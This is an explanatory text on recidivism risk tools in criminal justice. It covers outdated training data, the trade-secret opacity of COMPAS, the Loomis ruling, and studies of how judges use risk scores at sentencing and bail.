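A tool that predicts whether someone will reoffend within five years has to be developed with data on people released at least five years earlier. A tool completed in 2026 can therefore use people released in 2021 at the latest, many of whom were sentenced well before that. If a court keeps the tool for ten years, judges in 2036 will be relying on data about people released at least 15 years earlier.

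Catalonia's prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to inform decisions on parole and prison conditions, but it often lacks recent data. It predicts whether a released person will return to prison under a new sentence within five years. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) report that working out who has reoffended is itself slow. Staff have to label cases by hand using a complex set of legal rules. For instance, a return to prison doesn't count if it is for a crime committed before the person's first term. The prison system does not do this labelling regularly.

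Singh and Castillo turned the rules into a program, which exactly reproduced the official labels for releases from 2010 to 2015. This removes the delay caused by labelling but not the five-year wait. A person who reoffends after six months can count as a reoffender at once, but nobody can count as a non-reoffender until the five years are up. For 2015 to 2018, Singh and Castillo could therefore train their models only on people who had already reoffended.

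The models were tested on people released in 2019. Of those released between 2010 and 2014, 44% had reoffended within five years, compared with 29% of the 2019 group. The pandemic fell within the later group's five years and may explain part of the drop. The false positive rate of the simple points-based model rose from 26% in the training data to 43% in the 2019 group. The extra reoffenders in the training data probably contributed to this rise, but any real fall in reoffending would have contributed too.

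A shorter follow-up can show sooner that a tool's predictions are going out of date. The US federal prison system's tool, PATTERN, helps determine how much time prisoners can earn towards early release by taking part in programmes. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) followed 40,293 people who left federal prison in fiscal 2019. Within one year, 27% had been rearrested or returned to federal custody, compared with 45% within three years. So 60% of those who reoffended within three years had done so within the first year. For violent crime the figure was 41%, so a one-year check would be a weaker guide. Agencies can also use incomplete follow-ups, as Craik and colleagues did, by counting a person as free of reoffending only for the period the records cover.

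### What agencies have changed

Federal law requires an annual check of PATTERN, which is unusual. The first check, in January 2021, found mistakes in how the developers had coded and scored the factors. Officials corrected the data and estimated new weights. The *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reported AUCs from 0.75 to 0.79 for the resulting version. The prison system formally adopted that version in April 2022, when the attorney general also changed the cutoffs between risk categories for general reoffending. For people released in fiscal 2019, the AUC was between 0.745 and 0.776.

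The annual checks have found little sign that PATTERN has become worse at ranking people by risk, though an AUC does not measure changes in the base rate. The checks were more useful for finding human error. They have also repeatedly found that PATTERN overpredicts general reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people, and neither the new weights nor the new cutoffs removed the problem. The checks also run late, and the report on people released in fiscal 2019 did not come out until August 2024.

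Virginia's sentencing tool has had less frequent but larger changes. Ostrom and colleagues evaluated its pilot in six of the state's 31 judicial circuits. Rebuilds in 2002 and 2013 then changed both the list of factors and their weights, which can correct for a change in how a factor relates to reoffending, but the rebuilds were 11 years apart. Montana and colleagues report that gaps between updates of ten or even more than 15 years are common, and that New York City used a pretrial tool from 2003 until 2020 without updating it.

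A risk tool can stay in use even when a newer version exists. The Ministry of Justice developed a fourth version of OGRS, based on data about people from 2005 to 2008, which takes account of how long someone has gone without a new offence. The ministry never put it into use because the prison and probation service lacked the resources. The old version predicted about as well for new cases, but the newer one was better for people midway through supervision.

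A state that updates its tool more often by using only its newest cases has fewer people from whom to estimate each weight, so the estimates for small groups become unreliable. Montana and colleagues suggest keeping the older cases but giving them less influence. Without a tool, judges' predictions would still go out of date, because their sense of who reoffends also comes from past defendants.

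## Secret formulas and the defendant's right to contest a score

Whitcomb's lawyer may suspect that the "high" score is wrong, perhaps because the tool is out of date or because an officer misread a court record. To persuade the judge, the lawyer has to find the error and show that it matters. Four kinds of opacity can make this harder, and they need different remedies.

| What is hidden | Why | Remedy |
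|---|---|---|
| The formula | A company treats it as a trade secret | Disclosure to the defence, or a public tool |
| How the formula reaches a score | The model is too complex for a person to follow | A simpler model |
| Mistakes in the inputs | The defendant never sees the answers, or has no time to check them | A copy of the answers before the hearing |
| The score's effect on the sentence | The judge does not say how much weight it had | Reasons on the record |

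Solving one problem with a risk score can leave others in place. If a company published a random forest of 500 trees, the defence would have the formula but could not trace by hand how it produced Whitcomb's score. A one-page points table would make the calculation easy to follow, but the score would still be wrong if the officer had entered another man's conviction. Even if the table were public and the score correct, the judge could let it decide the sentence without mentioning it.

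### State v. Loomis

The best-known ruling on these questions is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He said he had driven it only afterwards, and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges: trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges under a deal that let the judge still consider them at sentencing.

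Loomis's presentence report included a COMPAS assessment, which rated him high risk on three 10-point scales: pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The report warned that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how severe a sentence. The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in choosing the sentence. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores. Loomis was sentenced to six years in prison and five under supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half years.

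Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge refused, saying the sentence would have been the same without the score.

On appeal, Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He said the secret formula kept him from checking that the court was sentencing him on accurate information. He also argued that the score described a group, although he had a right to a sentence based on his own case, and that COMPAS improperly took his sex into account.

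The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It held that Loomis could contest the score's accuracy by checking the answers behind it and disputing the score itself. It said that a score would raise a problem for individual sentencing if it decided the case, but that it gave the judge fuller information as one factor among several. The court also accepted that a tool that did not account for sex would misclassify both men and women. It left open whether the tool violated the Equal Protection Clause, because Loomis had not argued that it did.

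Under the court's conditions, judges may not use a COMPAS score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. Within these limits, judges may use scores to divert low-risk people from prison, to help assess whether supervision would be safe, and to set the terms of supervision.

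These rules are hard to apply together because a judge who decides that supervision would not be safe usually sends the defendant to prison. A score that influences that decision therefore also influences whether the defendant is locked up.

Every Wisconsin presentence report with a COMPAS score must now list these limits and carry five written warnings:

- The company has kept secret how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
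- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population. (The court said that agencies should update this warning once someone had.)
- The tool's makers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

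A later section describes an experiment that tested such warnings. The trial judge had not seen the warnings when he sentenced Loomis, but the Supreme Court upheld the sentence because he had given the score "little or no weight". The main evidence for this was the judge's statement after Loomis had challenged him. No one can check such a statement, and a judge may not know how much a number influenced him. *Weaponization of Trade Secret Law* (2024), a law review note, says the judge based the sentence on the three bar charts.

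Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack clarified that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers, yet had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe, even though she thought "the court needed all the help it could get."

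### Whether checking the inputs is enough

The court had to distinguish Loomis's case from *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge passed a death sentence based partly on information that the defence never saw. According to the US Supreme Court's lead opinion, this denied the defendant due process. Loomis had the same copy of his assessment as the judge. It listed 21 questions and their answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times. He could correct those answers or argue that other facts showed the score was wrong.

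But correcting an answer helps only if the defendant can show that it changed the score. Suppose that Whitcomb's tool is a points table like the one invented earlier, and that "high" starts at 6 points. His lawyer discovers that the officer recorded a prison term he never served. The lawyer can see the answers and the label but not the points, and either of these formulas would fit:

| | Formula 1 | Formula 2 |
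|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 3 | 3 |
| Earlier imprisonment (recorded by mistake) | 2 | 1 |
| Recent arrest | 2 | 3 |
| Score with the mistake | 7 (high) | 7 (high) |
| Corrected score | 5 (low) | 6 (high) |

One wrong answer moved Whitcomb from low risk to high under formula 1 but did not change his category under formula 2. The agency could check whether the error changed his category by running the tool again with the right answer, which would not reveal the formula. But the defence would need a right to demand this before the hearing.

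*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who noticed a mistake on his COMPAS form only after the parole board had turned him down. He could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the mistake had affected his score. A defendant at sentencing who saw only the answers on the form and the risk label would be in the same position.

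Long forms make mistakes more likely. If officers got 1% of answers wrong at random, about 75% of completed 137-item COMPAS forms would contain at least one error, and about 40% would contain two or more. Rudin and colleagues overestimate the effect when they suggest that this error rate could put several mistakes on almost every form. Many of these errors would not affect the risk score, because most items concern needs such as housing or treatment. Equivant says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment has only six inputs. But some inputs combine several answers, and Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 answers behind the violence score. At the same error rate, 23% of forms would have a mistake among those 26, compared with 5% for a five-factor table like Virginia's for larceny.

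Defendants also cannot find a fault in the formula by checking the answers. Loomis believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said the tool only compared each person with others of the same sex. The court never found out who was right, but it held that taking sex into account made the scores more accurate.

The answers also do not show how well the tool predicts. The studies the court reviewed had conflicting results. A 2007 report for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study for the same system found that the general score met the conventional standard of 0.70, but the violence score did not. The court said it could not judge the science and left trial judges to decide how much weight a score deserved. Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect due process.

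Secrecy is a problem for judges too. The trial judge said that the COMPAS score reinforced what Loomis's record already suggested. According to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, the score rests largely on criminal history, so the judge may have counted the same arrests twice. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett pointed out that the judge understood the calculation no better than the defence did. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) add in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that a judge who does not know how many points the tool gives for a criminal record cannot sensibly adjust the score for something it leaves out, such as a new drug treatment programme. A judge could also easily misread a score without knowing that COMPAS leaves the current charge out of its risk scores. In Broward County, a man charged with kidnapping got the lowest possible score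 because he had no earlier record.

### Rulings in other states

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, so the ruling binds courts only in Wisconsin. The Indiana Supreme Court had taken a similar position in *Malenchik v. State* (2010), which the Wisconsin Supreme Court quoted with approval. The Indiana court encouraged judges to use risk assessment tools when deciding how a person serves a sentence, but not as a reason to make the sentence harsher or more lenient, or to set its overall length.

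In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals held that a trial judge had violated due process by refusing to let a defendant see the full LSI-R assessment that affected the terms of his probation. In *State v. Gordon* and *State v. Guise* (2018), the Iowa Supreme Court did not decide whether due process allows risk scores at sentencing, because neither defendant had raised the issue at the hearing. Whitcomb's lawyer would therefore be wise to object before the judge passes sentence, even without yet knowing what is wrong with the score.

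### What outsiders could reconstruct of COMPAS

Rudin and colleagues tried to work out the COMPAS formula from scores that Broward County had used before trial. Northpointe's guide describes the violence score as a weighted sum. Being older, or older at first arrest, lowers the score, while scales for past violence, breaches of supervision, and work and education raise it. If that description were exact, each extra year of age would lower the score by the same amount.

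To test this, the researchers looked at the lowest raw score at each age. These scores should belong to people whose first arrest was at their current age and who have no other risk factors, so only age should affect them. Plotted against age, the scores should have formed a straight line, but they formed a curve. Each year of age lowered the violence score by about 0.2 up to about age 22, but by less than 0.03 after 48.

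Besides comparing error rates, ProPublica ran a regression that seemed to show higher scores for Black defendants even after adjusting for age and criminal history. The regression sorted people into three broad age bands, but the median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, so this rough adjustment could make an effect of age look like an effect of race. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the scores and modelled the rest, adding race barely improved the fit. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known. The gap in error rates remains, but they found a similar though smaller gap in a rule that predicted an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under.

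They also found that criminal history explained surprisingly little of the scores. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including attempted robbery with a deadly weapon, had a violence score of 1. The researchers suspected missing or mistaken inputs but could not check, because they had none of the answers about work, education or drug use, and nobody outside the company could confirm the reconstruction.

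Two Northpointe representatives, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replied that the formula in the guide was an informal description that did not cover how the company transforms variables. They said that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges, and that every agency using the tool already has full access to its variables and scoring process.

Rudin and colleagues took the reply about transformations as a sign that their age curve was right. But when they repeated the analysis with arrests, the link with criminal history became somewhat clearer, which weakens their earlier finding. Even careful outsiders can misjudge a formula they cannot see. Whatever access the agencies have did not help in *Loomis*, where the state's own lawyer could not explain to the court how the tool worked.

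### Simpler models or added explanations

A state could keep a secret or complex model and add a second program to explain its scores. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that this is not enough. Such a program only approximates the original, and several approximations can fit about equally well while giving different reasons. In the Broward data, for example, some good approximations of COMPAS used race and others did not. A defendant who received one of these explanations would learn a possible reason for the score, but not necessarily the real one.

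An interpretable model needs no separate explanation. Rudin and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. They do not recommend using the rule, but its faults are easy to see. Whitcomb is 24, so it would flag him only if he had more than three earlier offences, and his lawyer would know exactly which records to check.

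Virginia's data and the bail studies suggested that simple models lose little accuracy. Wang and colleagues found the same with pretrial data from Broward County and Kentucky. They predicted six kinds of reoffending, each over six months and over two years. Models too complex to follow were not significantly better than interpretable ones on any of the twelve predictions. Several interpretable models also predicted better than COMPAS or the Public Safety Assessment, a published pretrial tool, in the place where they were trained, but models trained in one state tended to do worse in the other. In her *Loomis* opinion, Abrahamson cited a study of parole data in which four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted as well as COMPAS.

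When Dressel and Farid found that a formula using two facts did about as well as COMPAS, Equivant said the result confirmed the quality of COMPAS, since the tool reached an AUC of about 0.70. The company also suspected that the researchers had tested their formula on the same data they built it on, which would exaggerate its accuracy. But even if COMPAS is as good as Equivant says, that is no reason to prefer a secret tool over a public one that performs equally well.

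A public formula does not prevent input errors. Rudin and colleagues describe a Californian with a long record whom a court released before trial after someone entered too low a figure for his criminal history into a simple, published scoring system. He murdered a bystander after his release. Getting rid of scores would not make decisions transparent either, because judges' reasoning can be just as hard to see. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared similar bail cases in Harris County, Texas. Magistrates' decisions matched their own in similar cases 76% of the time, but matched other magistrates' decisions only about 55% of the time.

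### The case against trade secrets

Companies have a commercial reason to keep formulas secret. An Equivant executive, quoted in Stanford Rewired's *Data and Discretion*, called the algorithms a core piece of the business. If competitors could copy them freely, companies might spend less on developing the tools. Rudin and colleagues answer that academics already build equally accurate models at no cost to the courts.

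The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues that companies should have no special privilege to withhold trade secrets from criminal defendants. In business disputes, judges often require a company to show its secrets to the other side under a protective order, which limits who may see them and what they may do with them. A similar order could let Whitcomb's expert examine a formula without giving it to Equivant's competitors. Wexler contends that a privilege would therefore let companies hide more than they need to, and would put their commercial interests ahead of a defendant's liberty.

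Courts have sometimes ordered such disclosure for evidence of guilt. In *United States v. Ellis*, a federal court made a company give the defence its code for analysing DNA. Defendants have less power to demand it at sentencing, where the ordinary rules of evidence do not apply. For that reason, the Wisconsin court declined to consider whether COMPAS would meet the standard for scientific evidence at trial.

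The law protects trade secrets more broadly than other intellectual property. Moore (2017), in *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice*, notes that copyright law allows fair use and patent law requires inventors to describe their inventions in detail, while trade secret law lacks comparable limits. According to Rudin and colleagues, Northpointe was seeking a patent in 2020. A patent would have made its model public while still protecting it from copying.

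*Weaponization of Trade Secret Law* makes a narrower proposal, under which companies could keep the algorithm secret but not its training data, performance statistics or a description of its method. Equivant has already disclosed some of this for a pretrial tool. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) reports that the tool's developers started with 38 candidate variables. Such information would help a lawyer question whether a tool suits a defendant, but would not show how much one wrong answer had changed the score.

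States can avoid the conflict by choosing tools they are free to publish, as Virginia does. The Partnership on AI's *Requirement 8* notes that several countries publish the details of their models. *Privatizing Sentencing*, another law review note, urges legislatures to make sure judges can understand the scores they receive. Otherwise, it warns, private developers make policy choices with little public control, and those choices affect sentences.

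### What a defence lawyer needs

A notice to US federal defenders, *AI Shaping Federal Courtrooms and Federal Defense* (2025), calls the ability to contest such evidence indispensable to effective representation. For Whitcomb's score, his lawyer would need:

- **The inputs.** The lawyer needs every recorded answer and where it came from, early enough to compare them with court files and ask Whitcomb about them.
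- **The weights and cutoffs.** With these, the lawyer can recalculate the score and show the judge whether a correction changes the category.
- **The validation data.** An expert needs to know whom the developers studied, when and where, what they counted as reoffending, and whether the predicted rates matched the observed ones.
- **Error rates for similar people.** A tool can be right on average but wrong for young burglars with steady jobs.

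Suppose the state's records include 200 such burglars whom the tool rated "high", and 70 of them reoffended. That is 35%, well below the 60% in the manual, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a large gap. If the records included only 20 such burglars and 7 reoffended, the rate would still be 35%, but the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points either way. The lawyer therefore needs both the rates and the number of people each rate is based on.

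None of this would show how much the score influenced the sentence. For that, the lawyer has to ask the judge to say on the record what part the score played and which other facts support the sentence.

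## How judges respond to risk scores

Judges may not know how much a risk score influenced a sentence, so researchers compare decisions that people made with a score against similar decisions they made without one. Some use fictional cases, where they control everything the judge reads. Others use court records, which cover real defendants but leave out much of what the judge saw and heard.

### Experiments with fictional cases

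In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) asked 340 judges with sentencing experience to choose probation, jail or prison for a man convicted of a drug offence. Each judge read one of four versions of the case. The man was either a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree, and each was presented with or without a risk assessment, which was the same for both men. The table shows the chance that a judge chose jail or prison.

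| | Poorer defendant | Richer defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Without a risk assessment | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| With a risk assessment | 61.2% | 44.4% |

The assessment reversed which man the judges were more likely to incarcerate. Averaged over the two men, the chance of incarceration was 53% with or without the assessment, so comparing only the averages would have shown no effect. With about 85 judges per version, each percentage could be off by about 10 points, but chance is unlikely to explain a combined swing of 30 points.

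The researchers think poverty can affect a judge's view of a defendant in two opposite ways. It can make him seem less to blame, because he had fewer chances in life, but also more likely to offend again. In their view, a risk assessment draws the judge's attention to reoffending, so the judge treats poverty as a sign of risk rather than a reason to blame him less. This fits Starr's experiment, in which a score led people to give risk more weight.

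The effect would probably be smaller in real sentencing. In passages quoted in Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, the researchers say they chose a borderline case because that is where irrelevant facts are most likely to sway a judge. They tested one drug offence and one level of risk, and the judges never met the defendant.

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, studied how lay people use algorithmic advice. They built a pretrial tool with an AUC of 0.67, similar to the tools courts use, and recruited 554 people online. Each participant read descriptions of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be rearrested before trial. Participants earned more money for more accurate estimates. About half of them also saw the tool's estimate.

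Participants did better with the tool than without it, but still worse than the tool alone. The false positive rate was 17.7% for participants without the tool, 14.8% for those with it and 10.1% for the tool alone. Participants could not tell whether the tool had been accurate on the defendants they saw, and those who felt more confident did slightly worse.

To measure the tool's influence on predictions about each defendant, Green and Chen used a simple ratio:

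influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here c is the average estimate from people without the tool, t is the average from people with it, and r is the tool's own estimate. If people without the tool estimate 30%, people with it estimate 42% and the tool's estimate is 50%, the influence is (42 − 30)/(50 − 30), or 0.6. The actual average influence was 0.61, so participants gave the tool more weight than their own judgment.

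When the tool's estimate was higher than the participants' own, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. The resulting difference in predicted risk was small. The tool raised the average estimate by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, a gap that could be due to chance. Participants also went above the tool's estimate more often for Black defendants (30% of the time, against 22% for white defendants). Race itself did not explain this difference once Green and Chen accounted for other facts. Participants were adding risk for earlier arrests and convictions, which the tool had already counted.

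Participants could tell fairly well how strongly the tool had influenced them. A judge's own account, such as the *Loomis* judge's statement that the score had made no difference, may therefore have some value as evidence, although the participants had no sentence to defend on appeal.

Another experiment suggests much less influence. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) found that people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. This may be because they had already given an answer and held on to it, whereas Green and Chen's participants saw the advice before they answered. Both experiments tested lay people and asked them only to make predictions. Green and Chen later warned, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020), that better predictions may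 not produce better decisions if they lead officials to give more weight to risk and less to other aims. That concern is greatest at sentencing, where the other aims include giving offenders the punishment they deserve.

### What changed in Virginia

The best evidence from real sentencing comes from Virginia, where a risk tool recommends alternatives to jail or prison for people who score below a cutoff. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, who had nearly the same score but no recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. In the appendix to the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac estimate the difference at 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months. The margin of error runs from about 0.2 to 3.3 months, so the recommendation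 probably had an effect, but its size is uncertain.

This comparison applies only to people near the cutoff. To find the effect on the whole system, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who were eligible for a score with those who were not, before and after the tool went statewide in 2002. If incarceration had fallen by three points in both groups, something other than the tool would probably have caused it. The data covered about 64,600 people sentenced in fiscal years 2001 to 2004.

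| Outcome | Before the tool | Estimated change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to jail or prison | 79% | +1.0 point | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| Length of sentence | – | +4% | 0% to +9% |
| New felony conviction within three years | 19% | +0.8 points | −0.2 to +1.8 |

None of these changes is clearly different from zero, and given the margins of error, the improvements that the legislature and researchers hoped for are unlikely. When Stevenson and Doleac used six or eight years of data instead of four, they estimated that reoffending was about one percentage point higher than it would have been without the tool.

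The tool therefore changed who went to prison without reducing how many did. Sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high ones, and the link between predicted risk and sentence length became about a quarter stronger. The longer sentences are odd because the tool only ever recommends leniency. An unticked box was supposed to leave the ordinary guidelines in place, but some judges seem to have taken it as a warning.

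Judges also gave alternatives to fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for one, and the tool's influence appeared to decline over time. In a simulation where every low-risk defendant avoided jail and prison, the incarceration rate fell by 19 percentage points. It fell by 7 points if low-risk people who faced prison served 12 months in jail instead. Stevenson and Doleac concluded in the published version that strictly following the tool's recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences. Their simulations also suggested slightly more reoffending, on the assumption that people in prison would have behaved, if free, like released people with the same score.

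Moving prison time from low-risk to high-risk people should have prevented some crime, but apparently did not. Stevenson and Doleac considered three possible reasons. The first was that prison might have made high-risk people more likely to reoffend, which would cancel the benefit of holding them. But they found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. This conflicts with Laufer's findings in Philadelphia, but Stevenson and Doleac compared people on either side of a cutoff, so hidden differences between those whom judges imprison and those they release are less likely to distort their result.

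The tool might also have been too weak. Its AUC was only 0.58, and the researchers' own random forest reached just 0.59. They point out that low-level drug and property offenders are similar, which makes them hard to rank. The sentencing data most directly support the third explanation, that judges had aims that conflicted with the forecast, above all when the defendant was young.

### Youth lowers blame and raises risk

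A young burglar's higher risk of reoffending is a reason to imprison him for longer, to prevent further crimes, but he is also less to blame, which favours a shorter sentence. Virginia's tool counts youth only as a risk, so the judge has to make any allowance for lower blame.

Judges did make that allowance. Compared with older defendants, the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and lengthened their sentences by 12%. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 points and 53%. The appendix also shows how sentences differed among people with the same risk score, the same recommended sentence under the guidelines and the same judge:

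| Defendant | Sentence compared with otherwise similar defendants |
|---|---|
| Young | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

The tool in use at the time counted both youth and unemployment against a defendant, and judges partly offset each. Their leniency towards unemployed defendants is the opposite of what the vignette experiment might suggest, since a risk assessment there turned poverty into a reason for incarceration. The results are compatible, because judges in Virginia may have been even more lenient towards unemployed people before the tool was introduced. The before-and-after comparison shows this pattern for young defendants, towards whom judges became less lenient with the tool but remained lenient overall.

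Limiting retributivism lets a judge consider both a young offender's lower blame and his higher risk. The judge would set a lower range for the young burglar because he is less to blame, then use the risk score to choose a sentence within it. If a 40-year-old deserves one to three years and a 20-year-old deserves six months to two years, a high-risk 20-year-old could get two years but never three. A state that wants this result has to build the lower range into its guidelines, since a points table that adds points for youth favors longer sentences for young defendants. The state could instead drop age from the tool, but would then lose one of the best predictors of reoffending.

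### Mixed findings on race

Black defendants in Virginia had higher risk scores than white defendants, even when the guidelines recommended the same sentence. But Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that using the scores widened the racial gap in sentences statewide, partly because judges already sentenced Black defendants more harshly before they had scores. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in the length of Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'.

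The racial gap did widen in the courts where the low-risk recommendation seemed to influence judges most. This was partly because fewer Black defendants qualified for the recommendation, and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient towards a white defendant with a high score than towards a Black defendant with the same score. A validation study of the tool would detect only the first problem. If judges had always followed the tool's recommendations, the second would have disappeared, but in the simulations the racial gap might still have grown slightly because the scores themselves differed by race.

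Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence that risk tools had affected racial and ethnic groups differently. Lawson and colleagues also said that few of the studies were of high quality. The review does not rule out effects elsewhere like the one in Virginia's most responsive courts, because statewide averages may miss them.

### What judges say about the scores

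In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) looked at how Virginia's judges used the tool more than a decade after it went statewide. In 2016, 42% of the defendants rated low risk received an alternative sentence, but the rate varied widely among judges and circuits. A defendant's chance of an alternative sentence could therefore depend heavily on who heard the case, the kind of inconsistency that supporters hope a standard tool will reduce.

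Garrett and Monahan also surveyed the state's judges. A strong majority agreed that sentencing should take eligible defendants' risk of reoffending into account. A sizable minority disliked using the tool for this, and one judge who paid little attention to the worksheets added, "I also don't go to psychics." Judges had received almost no training on risk assessment, and some did not fully realise that it was available.

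Practical limits may matter as much as attitudes. A strong majority of the judges said their area lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment. A judge who believes a defendant poses little risk may still choose jail if the nearest drug treatment programme is full. In such a place, money for treatment might change sentencing far more than a more accurate score would.

Resistance can also come from the organisations in which judges work, a theme of *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), which studies judges who resisted a tool for predicting reoffending. Research on these tools tends to assume without evidence that judges rely on them uncritically, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, but the judges in Virginia did not.

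### A randomised trial at bail hearings

Virginia introduced its tool statewide all at once, so Stevenson and Doleac had to compare eligible defendants with ineligible ones. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem by randomly selecting the cases in which the judge saw a score. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to predict missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. A separate formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge may demand cash bail or accept a "signature bond", which requires a promise to return to court but no upfront payment.

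*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. In even-numbered cases only, staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard about the person's job, family and ties to the area.

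In the first year's data, the judge gave signature bonds to 705 of 943 people without the printout and to 705 of 948 people with it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed a slightly updated version of these data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and found that the printout increased the judge's agreement with the tool by 5.6 percentage points. The judge still departed from the tool's recommendation in about 30% of cases.

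Random assignment also avoids the selective labels problem. The share of people who would have committed a crime if everyone had received a signature bond is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups. Researchers can therefore estimate any difference in the judge's accuracy from who got a signature bond and what those people then did. Of the 705 people in each group, 211 committed a new crime without the printout and 202 with it. By a simple calculation from these figures, the share of wrong decisions was about 2 percentage points lower with the tool, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues used more refined methods and also found no significant change, overall or by race or sex. Imai and colleagues had seen hints that the tool made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men.

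The tool would have done worse than the judge if it had made the decisions alone. It recommended cash bail for many more people who would not have committed a new crime. Whether that counts against the tool depends on how a county weighs unnecessary cash bail against a release followed by a new crime. If the first error is at least 1.78 times as bad as the second, the judge's own decisions were better. At lower ratios the data did not show which was better, and the tool was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried.

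These results are interim and cover about 40% of the cases in the trial. The same judge decided cases with and without the printout, so if the printouts had changed how the judge thought about risk, they would also have influenced the cases without one and hidden part of the effect. The researchers reduced this danger by using only each person's first arrest in the study period, and they report evidence that earlier printouts did not affect later decisions.

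Bail decisions depend more on prediction than sentencing decisions do, so a score that has little effect on bail may have even less effect on sentencing. But the recommendation in the Dane County study concerned only cash bail, so the study cannot show how a "high risk" label affects the length of a prison sentence.

### When an override helps

An override is a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. Defenders of human discretion argue that judges can use overrides to correct the tool because they have information that it does not use. Whether overrides do correct the tool depends on judges' reasons for making them.

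Suppose a tool gives 100 people a 30% risk of reoffending and recommends releasing them all. About 30 of them would reoffend if released, but a judge detains 20 of the 100. If the judge picks people who have recently threatened a witness, which the tool does not record, perhaps 12 of the 20 would have reoffended. The risk among the 80 people released then falls to 18 in 80, or 22.5%. If the judge goes by demeanour and demeanour predicts nothing, only about 6 of the 20 would have reoffended, the same as if they had been chosen at random. The judge has then detained about 14 people who would not have reoffended, and the risk among those released is still about 30%. Overriding the tool because of a long criminal record can be just as useless, because the score already takes the record into account.

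Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured how often judges improved on an algorithm's recommendations by overriding them in real bail cases. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they compared lenient and strict judges to estimate how detained people would have behaved if released. They found that 90% of the judges made less accurate decisions when overriding the algorithm than it would have made, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm in accuracy and fairness.

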